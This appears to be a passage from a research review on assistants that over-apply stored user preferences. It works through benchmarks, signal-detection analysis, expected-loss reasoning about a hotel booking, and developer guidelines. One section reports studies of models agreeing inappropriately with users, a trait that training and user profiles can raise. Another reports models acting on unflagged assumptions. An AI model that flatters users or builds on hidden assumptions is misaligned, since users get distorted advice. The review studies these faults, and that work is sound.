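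Across the ten models, however, the pattern is weak. The correlation between how often a model applies suitable preferences and how often it misapplies preferences is about 0.5, and it drops below 0.1 without Mistral 7B. The four models in the table applied suitable preferences almost equally often, yet Gemini 3 Pro misapplied twice as many as GPT-5.2. Comparisons within a model are better evidence of the effect of a single setting. In both model families that the researchers tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised both rates.

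The instruction breaks this link. It cut misapplication by 19 to 74 percentage points but reduced the use of suitable preferences by only 1 to 4 points. The models could evidently tell many suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, but didn't do so without being told to. Memory wasn't the problem either, because all ten models could list all the user's preferences when asked.

### Right when judging, wrong when answering

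If models can tell which preferences fit, the mistake must occur between recognizing this and finishing the answer. To find out where, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, distinguish knowing whether a preference applies, deciding whether to apply it, and writing an answer that carries out the decision.

One study tested four open models on BenchPreS and RPEval. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how fully it reflected the suitable preferences (fulfillment) and the unsuitable ones (leakage). The contrast between recognizing unsuitable preferences and keeping them out of answers was sharpest in Gemma-4-31B. It correctly labeled 99% of the unsuitable BenchPreS preferences when it only had to mark each preference "Apply" or "Suppress", but its leakage score was 9.44 when it only had to answer.

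Jang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. These classifiers could usually distinguish suitable preferences from unsuitable ones even when the models were prompted for an answer, so the information was still present while the models were answering.

The models were asked to label the preferences first and then answer in the same reply, to separate deciding which preferences to apply from writing the answer. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model more often chose the wrong label and followed it than chose the right label and contradicted it. The models also usually labeled less accurately than when labeling was the whole task. Ministral-3-8B correctly labeled 84% of the unsuitable BenchPreS preferences when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to answer.

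A model that wrongly applies more preferences may have become worse at telling which preferences it should apply, or it may have become more inclined to answer "Apply" in every case. Signal detection theory calls the first a loss of sensitivity and the second a change in bias. Sensitivity is how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case, and bias is how readily they give one answer whatever the case. For example, a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast may be able to distinguish toast from a fire but have its threshold set too low.

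Human experiments have to infer the threshold from behavior, but a language model's probabilities can be read directly. Jang and colleagues give each preference the score

s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)

A positive score means that "Apply" is the likelier label. They then compare scores from prompts that differ only in what the model must do after labeling: nothing, write "Task completed.", or write a personalized answer. The model never reaches that second step, so any difference comes from the prospect of it. The measure of bias is the average change in the two groups' mean scores:

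shift = ½ (Δ suitable + Δ unsuitable)

The two groups would move closer together if the model had lost sensitivity, and both would move in the same direction if it had become biased. Jang and colleagues check sensitivity separately, by calculating how often a randomly chosen suitable preference scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one.

The prospect of writing an answer moved the scores towards "Apply" in all 12 combinations, by between 0.3 and 5.2. The prospect of writing "Task completed." had little effect or moved them the other way. For Ministral-3-8B on BenchPreS, the shift was about 3, enough to raise the probability of applying a preference from 5% to about 50%. Sensitivity changed by less than the margin for noise in 11 combinations, but it fell slightly in most of them and some of the margins were wide, so a small loss is possible.

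To correct the shift, Jang and colleagues estimated it on a fifth of the data, then subtracted it from every score before the model chose its label. Ministral-3-8B's success rate on unsuitable BenchPreS preferences rose from 15% to 71%. The correction had a smaller effect on finished answers. On RPEval's plainly stated preferences, leakage fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points for three models and not at all for Gemma.

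A simpler remedy worked better on BenchPreS. The model labels the preferences in one call, and a second call gives it those labels and asks for the answer. Here are Gemma's results:

| Procedure | Leakage (lower is better) | Fulfillment (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 9.44 | 8.23 |
| Label, then answer in the same reply | 1.83 | 6.81 |
| Label in one call, answer in another | **1.06** | 8.22 |

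Most of the leakage disappeared when Gemma had to write down its labels, even in the same reply and with the bias uncorrected. In ordinary use, the larger problem may therefore be that the model never makes a separate decision about each preference, which is a slightly different diagnosis from the one in the paper's title. When the model does make that decision, the bias makes it less accurate. Giving another model, GPT-OSS-20B, a larger reasoning budget left its leakage almost unchanged, so longer reasoning is not a substitute for deciding about each preference separately.

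### Why the two studies disagree about judging

Feng and colleagues found that models recognized few irrelevant preferences as irrelevant, even when labeling them was the only task. Jang and colleagues used preferences from the same dataset, and their models correctly labeled 74% to 81% of the irrelevant ones when the preferences were plainly stated. The studies differ in several ways, so their results are hard to compare.

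Jang and colleagues used different, newer models than Feng and colleagues. They also translated the data from Chinese into English and merged "support" and "dominate" into "Apply", leaving two labels. Merging the labels in Feng and colleagues' results would not have improved their figures, because calling an irrelevant preference "support" would still be a mistake. But models may make that mistake more often when they are offered a middle option, since "support" sounds like a safe compromise.

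The difference between the prompts may matter most. Jang and colleagues described the model as an expert at judging whether preferences should be applied or suppressed. Feng and colleagues described it as a personalized assistant and asked it to choose an "answer strategy". If the prospect of answering makes a model more likely to use preferences, that wording could have produced some of the bias that Jang and colleagues later measured. Nobody has tested this by giving the same models both prompts. Until someone does, neither 99% nor 12% is a fair general estimate of how well language models judge relevance.

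### Narrower answers

Applying a preference can also do harm by excluding other good options. A user with a stored preference for quiet might ask for weekend ideas in Lisbon and get only gardens, museums and hotels on back streets, though they would also have enjoyed a night of live music.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how many useful suggestions models leave out when they personalize advice. The study used 100 open-ended requests for advice and 50 invented users. The researchers pooled the suggestions that models made to all the users, about 20 per request, and marked which would be useful to each user. They then generated each personalized answer 20 times and calculated how many of the useful suggestions it included. They also checked whether the omissions were related to traits such as age or income.

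User profiles and retrieved memories worsened this narrowing by an average of 41.7% across 13 models. The study's most informative measure is the share of useful suggestions that remain, because a raw count of options would penalize an assistant for properly shortening the list. But annotators judged what was useful for fictional users, and real users might welcome fewer options.

### What five days of personalization did to people

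*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. For another, it received a profile based on a survey the person had filled in, and for a third, it received no information about the person.

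Participants clearly noticed the personalization. Over time, people in all three groups found the chatbot more useful and competent and felt closer to it, but personalization did not speed this up. It also did not affect how appropriate they found the responses or how much they regretted sharing information.

After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalization, by about 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know you too soon may feel presumptuous. That can't be the whole explanation, because the memory group's chatbot had no memories yet on the first day. It did have instructions to personalize, which may have changed its manner. The survey group's willingness to take advice later rose faster than the unpersonalized group's. People in the memory group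 also revealed more and more about themselves, though they didn't report doing so.

The trial weakens the argument that an assistant should apply preferences generously because people will value it more for remembering their preferences. But it did not measure whether the chatbot used personal details where they didn't belong, and it covered relationship advice, where most personal details are relevant.

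### Why models over-personalize

One explanation is that models copy from their context. Feng and colleagues looked at a user who liked lively gatherings and wanted a Valentine's Day present for a moody cat. Words such as "lively" and "reunion" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the stored preference and a much higher chance with it. This was a single case, and the researchers picked the words by hand. The BenchPreS results also fit this explanation, since most models failed especially often to leave out nicknames and emojis, which are the easiest preferences to copy.

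However, copying can't explain everything. Jang and colleagues measured the shift towards "Apply" before the model began its answer. Both labels appeared in the prompt, so repeating words from a stored preference would not make one more likely than the other.

Another explanation is that training rewards models for showing that they have paid attention. Yoon and colleagues suspect that developers train models to follow preferences but seldom to refrain from applying them. The closest test is in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the sources of a related fault, inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something it should question.

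Human ratings were a weak source of inappropriate agreement. In three large collections, people more often preferred the more agreeable response, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often in cases where agreement was right. Automated grading seemed a more likely source. When the researchers asked a language model to write criteria for grading "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded validating users' views and penalized challenging them. The researchers then trained a small model using criteria for 20 such values, and using reversed versions of the same criteria. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original criteria and 36.9% with the reversed ones. It was higher with the original criteria for all 20 values, but the researchers had chosen values that were likely to show this difference.

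The same study found a larger effect from personal information in the prompt. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone does not explain the increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore make it plausible that training can teach a model to please users too readily. But agreeing with a false claim differs from putting a vase on a packing list, and no study has checked whether raters or automated graders prefer answers that visibly mention what the user once said.

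Some errors may also come from missing information. A note that says "prefers quiet hotels" leaves out why the user wanted quiet and on what occasion. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *CUPID* that research on personalization often treats preferences as fixed across tasks, when they change with the context. If a note doesn't record when a preference applies, even good judgment can't recover that information. This probably explains some of the borderline cases in RPEval, where people also made mistakes. It does not explain the jokes sent to a tenant screening company, because the annotators agreed unanimously about those tasks and Gemma judged nearly all of the unsuitable preferences correctly from the same notes.

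The evidence best supports the view that models usually have enough information to decide whether a preference is relevant but don't make that decision separately. When they do, they lean towards applying the preference. Training is the most likely source of that lean, though the evidence is indirect. Better notes would help with the cases that people also find hard.

### From stored preferences to a passing remark

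Most of the tests in these studies mainly examine whether a preference belongs in the answer at all. A user who says "Somewhere quiet would be nice" while asking for a hotel has largely settled that question, so an assistant that considered quiet would be right nearly every time. The studies' failure rates should therefore not be applied to this remark, and GPT-5's score of 12% on irrelevant preferences does not measure how it would treat it.

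How much weight a wish for quiet should get remains an open question, and these benchmarks barely measure it. BenchPreS records only whether a preference shows up in the answer. Jang and colleagues merged the labels "support" and "dominate" because they were studying whether to apply a preference, not how strongly. RPEval keeps the two labels separate, and GPT-4.1 chose the right label for only 34% of the preferences that should have supported an answer. If it mostly labeled them "dominate" instead, that would resemble treating a mild wish for quiet as a strict rule. Yet when GPT-4.1 wrote full answers, it handled all of these preferences acceptably, mixing personal suggestions with general ones.

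Findings about the position of a preference apply better to passing remarks. In PrefEval, preferences lost influence as more conversation separated them from the question. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, a profile had its largest effect when it came directly before the question. A remark inside the request is closer still, so a model is unlikely to overlook it and more likely to give it too much weight.

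If the prospect of answering biases a model towards applying a preference, it might also make the model give that preference more weight. The two-hotel test, in which the quieter room becomes steadily more expensive, could show whether it does. In one group of runs, the model would book a hotel straight away. In the other, a separate call would first estimate how many extra euros a quiet room is worth to this user, and the model making the booking would receive that figure. If the model consistently paid more for quiet in the first group, the bias would affect how much weight it gives a preference as well as whether it uses one.

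## Choosing what to do under uncertainty about the user's meaning

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel and adds, "Somewhere quiet would be nice." Even if the assistant knows how likely each reading of that remark is, acting on the most likely one can lead it to book the wrong hotel, because some mistakes are worse for the user than others.

### Weighing the mistakes

The assistant can consider only quiet and book the Convent, weight quiet heavily and book the Courtyard, or use quiet only as a tie-breaker and book the Avenue. The table shows a hypothetical loss for each choice under each reading. A loss of zero means the user gets the hotel that suits them best.

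| Choice | Exhaustive | Salient | Incidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet alone (Convent) | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Quiet weighted heavily (Courtyard) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Quiet as a tie-breaker (Avenue) | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The worst mistake is to choose an expensive hotel nearly an hour from the venue for a user who gives quiet no special weight. The mildest is to choose a room slightly noisier than the Convent's for a user who cares only about quiet.

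The expected loss of a choice is the sum of its losses under each reading of the remark, each multiplied by the probability of that reading. In the RSA example, the exhaustive, salient and incidental readings had probabilities of 0.19, 0.62 and 0.19 if the user volunteered the remark, and 0.11, 0.42 and 0.47 if the assistant had asked about noise. If the user volunteered the remark, the expected loss of choosing the Courtyard is 0.19 × 1 + 0.62 × 0 + 0.19 × 3 = 0.76.

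| Choice | Remark volunteered | Remark prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet alone (Convent) | 4.00 | 5.44 |
| Quiet weighted heavily (Courtyard) | **0.76** | **1.52** |
| Quiet as a tie-breaker (Avenue) | 3.62 | 2.34 |

After the prompted remark, the incidental reading is the most likely, and the Avenue is the best hotel under that reading. The Courtyard still has the lower expected loss, because the Avenue would be a bad mistake under either of the other readings, which have a combined probability of 0.53. If the probability of the exhaustive reading stayed at 0.11, the probability of the incidental reading would have to reach about 0.59 before the Avenue became the better choice.

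The Courtyard is also the best choice by the hotels' scores. When satisfaction is a weighted sum, the hotel with the lowest expected loss is the one that scores highest at the average weight on quiet. After either remark, that average is in the range where the Courtyard scores highest.

An assistant that doesn't trust its probability estimates has another reason to choose the Courtyard. The user can lose at most 3 there, compared with 8 at the Convent and 6 at the Avenue. The same kind of worst-case comparison favored the literal robot over the pedagogic one.

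### When a question is worth its cost

Now suppose the assistant can ask the user which reading is right, and the time and irritation of answering amount to a loss of 1. The assistant will then book the right hotel, so the total loss from asking is 1. After the volunteered remark, booking the Courtyard has an expected loss of only 0.76, so the assistant should book it without asking. After the prompted remark, the expected loss is 1.52, so the assistant should ask.

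The first question about noise revealed little, so the assistant can follow up by asking about a trade-off, such as "Would you take a tram to the venue to get a quieter room?" Users who care little about noise have a reason to say no.

Few questions resolve all the uncertainty about what the user meant. Suppose the answer resolves it with probability q and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After the prompted remark, the expected loss from asking is then 1 + (1 − q) × 1.52, which is less than the 1.52 from acting without asking only if q is above about 0.66.

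A question is also less useful if the assistant can't act on the answer. If the Courtyard is full, the best remaining choice after the volunteered remark is the Avenue, with an expected loss of 3.62, even though there is an 81% chance that quiet matters most to this user. A user who cares most about quiet, but also about other things, loses 4 at either remaining hotel, so asking would reduce the expected loss by only 1.14 and is barely worthwhile.

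The losses also depend on whether the user can undo the booking. For each set of booking terms, the table shows the best hotel to book without asking and its expected loss.

| Terms | Remark volunteered | Remark prompted |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Courtyard, 0.76 | Courtyard, 1.52 |
| Free cancellation everywhere (all losses a quarter as large) | Courtyard, 0.19 | Courtyard, 0.38 |
| No refunds anywhere (all losses three times as large) | Courtyard, 2.28 | Courtyard, 4.56 |
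| No refunds at the Convent or the Courtyard (only their losses three times as large) | Courtyard, 2.28 | Avenue, 2.34 |

Multiplying every loss by the same number doesn't change which hotel is best, but it can change whether the assistant should ask. The assistant should never ask if cancellation is free, and should ask even after a volunteered remark if there are no refunds. When only the quieter hotels refuse refunds, asking is still best. But if the assistant can't reach the user then and has to book at once, it should now choose the Avenue after the prompted remark.

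Free cancellation protects users less than you would expect from these figures if they discover the mistake too late to cancel. They can see the price and location before arriving, but may not learn about the traffic until the first night.

### Acting, assuming, offering and asking

Between booking silently and asking first, the assistant can book and state what it assumed, or offer hotels that differ on the doubtful criterion.

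The assistant might state its assumption by saying, "I've booked the Courtyard, which is on a back street. I assumed you wouldn't mind a short tram ride." Suppose that reading this adds 0.2 to the user's loss, and that the user notices a wrong assumption half the time and can then switch hotels with no further loss. The expected loss is 0.58 after the volunteered remark and 0.96 after the prompted one, so stating the assumption is better than booking silently and narrowly better than asking. If the user notices only a quarter of wrong assumptions, the expected loss after the prompted remark rises to 1.34, and the assistant should ask first. If the booking can't be changed, stating the assumption afterwards can help only with the next trip.

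The assistant can ask by offering options, so that the user answers by choosing a hotel. It could offer the Courtyard and the Avenue, describing the noise, price and journey for each. A list of three quiet hotels would be much less useful, because the user's choice wouldn't show what they would give up for quiet. Leaving out the Convent adds only 0.11 to the expected loss after the prompted remark, because only a user who cares about nothing but quiet would miss it.

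An open question works better when the assistant has no good candidates yet, or when the answer will guide a long search. But a request usually leaves several things unsettled, and asking about each one separately would soon be more trouble than a poor booking. The assistant can instead list all its assumptions in one message and ask the user to correct any that are wrong.

OpenAI (2025) gives an example of this in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. A user asks for a business trip to London with a hotel near Canary Wharf and tells the assistant to book everything. In the recommended reply, the assistant lists the dates and the hotel area, assumes non-stop flights, proposes a total budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections before booking. The user hadn't mentioned money, and an assistant that followed the exhaustive reading would have taken this silence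 as permission to spend any amount.

OpenAI also warns that too many requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically. Each needless question then makes later answers less reliable, and the figure of 1 doesn't include this effect.

### What people want from an unsure assistant

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied which of these responses people prefer. It distinguished preferences that the user has stated and not contradicted, preferences with thin or ambiguous evidence, and preferences that newer evidence has overturned. Three annotators read each of 500 conversations in five languages and chose the reply they preferred.

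| Preferred reply | Settled preference | Uncertain preference | Revised preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the preference | **90.4%** | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | **28.4%** | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Acknowledges a change and updates | 1.2% | 9.5% | **26.2%** |

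In one conversation, a user who normally books three-star hotels says they might spend more on a reunion weekend but haven't decided. The assistant should ask whether to stay with three-star hotels or look at four-star ones.

When a preference was uncertain, annotators clearly didn't want the assistant to just act on it, but they were almost evenly split between asking, checking and offering options. Which of those the assistant chooses may matter less than whether it avoids acting silently. The annotators may have underestimated how annoying questions are, because they were judging fictional users' conversations and never had to answer the questions themselves.

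Dey and colleagues then tested eight language models on about 25,000 turns of conversation. The models either picked one of four replies, two of which were suitable, or wrote their own.

| Average across the models | Settled | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked a suitable reply | 90% | 82% | 84% |
| Wrote a suitable reply | 83% | 37% | 48% |
| Wrote a reply that mainly acted on the known preference | 83% | 59% | 52% |

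The models recognized a suitable reply far more often than they wrote one. When the researchers told them which kind of reply to give, the models complied 95% of the time, so their difficulty was choosing the kind. Jang and colleagues similarly found that models can judge whether a preference applies and still misuse it when they answer.

Dey and colleagues name two opposite errors. In epistemic overreach, the assistant builds its reply on an assumption it doesn't flag, or treats the user as having changed their mind when they haven't. For example, a user with an Android phone asks how to set up an automation, and the assistant replies that the user seems to be switching from Spotify to YouTube Music. In over-probing, the assistant asks about something the user has already settled.

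The models more often asked too little than too much. Only 18% of their replies about uncertain preferences mainly asked for information, compared with 7% of their replies about settled preferences, where asking was unnecessary. When annotators sorted the models' failures by type, failing to ask for needed information was the most common one for uncertain preferences, at 38.8%.

Prompting didn't fix this reliably. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the share of suitable replies by 4.7 percentage points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for settled ones. The models seem to have become more cautious overall without getting much better at telling when caution was needed. Training worked better in four open models. Rewarding correct behavior alone raised the average share of suitable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%, and adding a reward for matching the model's internal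 choice of strategy to people's preferences raised it to 65.5%.

The scoring probably exaggerates the problem. It classified each reply by its main strategy, so a reply that acted on a preference and also asked a question could count as a failure. When the researchers accepted any reply that contained a suitable strategy, the figures for uncertain and revised preferences rose to 49% and 57%. The five strategies also leave out acting on a stated assumption, which can be the best response in the hotel example.

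The benchmark also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. An assistant that was unsure whether the user wanted quiet but could cancel the booking for free would be right to book without asking, and the benchmark would mark it wrong. The results are good evidence that models respond too similarly to firm and doubtful preferences, but they can't show how often an assistant should ask.

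### Whether people favor what they say matters

Asking people about weights helps only if their answers predict what they will like. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this using PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of AI responses from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first rated how important it was to them that a response had attributes such as being factual, creative or safe. They then held several conversations. In each, up to four language models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

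If stated priorities predict what people reward, participants who put factuality first should give more extra credit than others to factual answers. Whether they did depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. When the measures came from the text itself, such as the density of numbers and capitalized words for factuality, a one-standard-deviation increase in an attribute's priority raised its effect on scores by an average of 0.09 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of how factual, creative or safe each model's answers were, the average was 0.93 points.

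So people did tend to favor the qualities they said mattered, but only when those qualities were judged by other people's perceptions. If the same is true of hotels, a user who says that quiet matters most is likely to prefer a hotel that other guests call quiet. An assistant that judges quiet by the distance to the nearest main road may disappoint the user, even if it gives quiet the right weight.

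Length was the feature most strongly associated with scores, though the survey hadn't asked about it. Responses one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Participants' requests for shorter answers in their written feedback predicted a weaker association, even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the surveyed attributes did not detectably improve this prediction.

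One reason to ask "Would you pay €30 more for a room at the back?" instead of "How important is quiet?" is that people tend to answer general questions by saying that everything is important. For example, when study participants rated the importance of helpfulness, factuality and fluency on a scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings were all between 86 and 90.

Stated priorities were nearly useless for predicting individual choices. A simple model of average taste put 65.8% of pairs of responses in the order the participant preferred. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of adding stated priorities to this model, and none detectably improved it. The most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of average taste added 1.11. People did differ consistently in what they rewarded, but about six conversations per person were too few to estimate those differences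 well.

An assistant may therefore gain more from good defaults than from a detailed profile of a new user. The result may not carry over fully to hotels, whose prices and locations are much easier to measure than the creativity of a paragraph. It also concerns what people want in general, while a user who asks for quiet on this trip provides more specific information than a survey answer does.

### Words, interests and roles

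The assistant can't minimize losses until somebody decides what counts as a loss. Suppose a user writes, "All I care about is quiet." The assistant knows that the Convent costs more than the user's employer will reimburse, but can't tell whether the user knows. An assistant that defers to the user's stated words books the Convent. One that serves the user's inferred interests books the Courtyard. One that follows the standards of a good travel agent mentions the reimbursement limit before booking anything.

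The case for deference is that users have the right to decide about their own trips. Deference also makes the assistant predictable and leaves less room for it, or the company that built it, to substitute its own idea of what is good for people. OpenAI gives a similar reason for having its models follow instructions instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own initiative. It argues that if the models used the company's view of what is good for society to choose which instructions to obey, the company would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

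Deference gives much less guidance when the user's words don't state a weight. "Somewhere quiet would be nice" isn't an instruction to ignore price, so booking the Convent isn't clearly more faithful to it than booking the Courtyard. Someone who thinks it is more faithful would prefer the Convent after the volunteered remark only if they counted departing from the user's words as a loss of more than 3.24. At that point, asking the user would involve a far smaller loss than booking either hotel, and it would respect their authority more.

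Serving inferred interests makes sense because people leave out things they care about, as Bond and colleagues' students did. But the assistant may infer the wrong interests and act on them where the user can't see. Such a mistake is harder for the user to correct than an instruction they wrote, because they don't know the assistant has made it. The argument for inferring interests is therefore much stronger when the assistant fills a gap than when it overrides something the user clearly said.

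In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question the assumption behind both views that the user already has a set of preferences for the assistant to satisfy. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that preferences change over time and with context. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that there is no rate at which a person would trade one for the other.

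This is a serious challenge to the loss table. The user may not have decided how much quiet matters relative to price until someone shows them two hotels. In that case none of the three readings is true yet, and a question helps the user form a preference instead of revealing one. The assistant's wording then matters a great deal, because "Is a good night's sleep worth €30?" and "Would you give up breakfast for a quieter street?" could leave the same person with different preferences.

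Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles. A system with a narrow job would follow standards for that job, while a general assistant would follow standards that express the ideal of a good assistant, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. They offer this as a broad research agenda and don't claim to settle the question. They also accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other. Booking a hotel is arguably one of these, since travelers often exchange money for comfort.

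*In conversation with AI* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) similarly argues that Grice's maxims need refining before anyone can use them to judge AI systems, because conversations have different purposes. A scientific assistant should make only claims that the evidence supports, or say how uncertain its claims are. A moderator of political debate should put more emphasis on civility and tolerance, and a storyteller may make things up.

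By the same reasoning, "somewhere quiet would be nice" could call for different responses from a company travel desk and a luxury concierge. The travel desk should look for the quietest room within the company's limit, while the concierge might reasonably suggest the Convent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that an assistant can help people understand the values that govern a conversation. The travel desk could do this by saying at the start that it looks for rooms within the limit first.

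Role-based standards have a weakness, which is that someone has to define the role. A booking site that earns commission might define a good assistant as one that sells expensive rooms, which is one reason to give users a say in the standards. The standards also don't resolve the original disagreement, because a good travel agent both listens to clients and looks after their interests, and any useful account of the role has to specify what the agent should do when these conflict. This is easy in the reimbursement example, because telling the user about the limit serves both aims. It is harder when the user has heard the warning and still wants the Convent, though most people would probably then expect the agent to book it.

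### Developers' published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec says the assistant should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. The assistant should consider the intent and context behind an instruction, including goals the user has left implicit, as well as its wording. But it must not pursue goals on its own that the instructions neither state nor logically require. In OpenAI's example, a user is having trouble with a peer, and the assistant can suggest how to approach the peer but must never contact them on its own initiative.

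The second rule probably doesn't forbid the assistant from considering price, though a strict reading might suggest it does because the hotel user never mentioned price. Under another rule, the assistant should generally assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person, and should avoid trivial questions. An average traveler cares about price, so the exhaustive reading is a poor default under these rules.

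When the user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the assistant to give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, and to state assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. When acting for the user, it should minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. Both rules fit the analysis of the three hotels. The Courtyard is the robust choice because booking it is never a very bad mistake, and a non-refundable booking is a reason to ask first.

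The Model Spec's rules on interpreting requests describe what OpenAI intends, and the company says its models don't yet fully follow them. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, but the changes listed for December 2025 and August 2026 in its *Model Release Notes* don't mention these rules. In Dey and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handled uncertain preferences better than the other seven models, but only 62% of its replies were suitable.

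Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, describes the values and behavior the company wants from them. Anthropic prefers to give reasons for the behavior it wants, so that a model can apply broad principles in new situations. It accepts that specific rules make behavior more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps some for high-stakes cases. But it warns that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, or when a model follows them too rigidly.

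A developer could easily test a rule that always gives a mentioned criterion twice the weight of an unmentioned one, and users could learn to expect it. But the rule would give quiet too much weight when a user wrote "a nice quiet hotel" out of habit, and too little when a user described a partner who wakes at the slightest noise. A model with good judgment could tell these cases apart, but users would find it harder to predict how much weight it would give their words.
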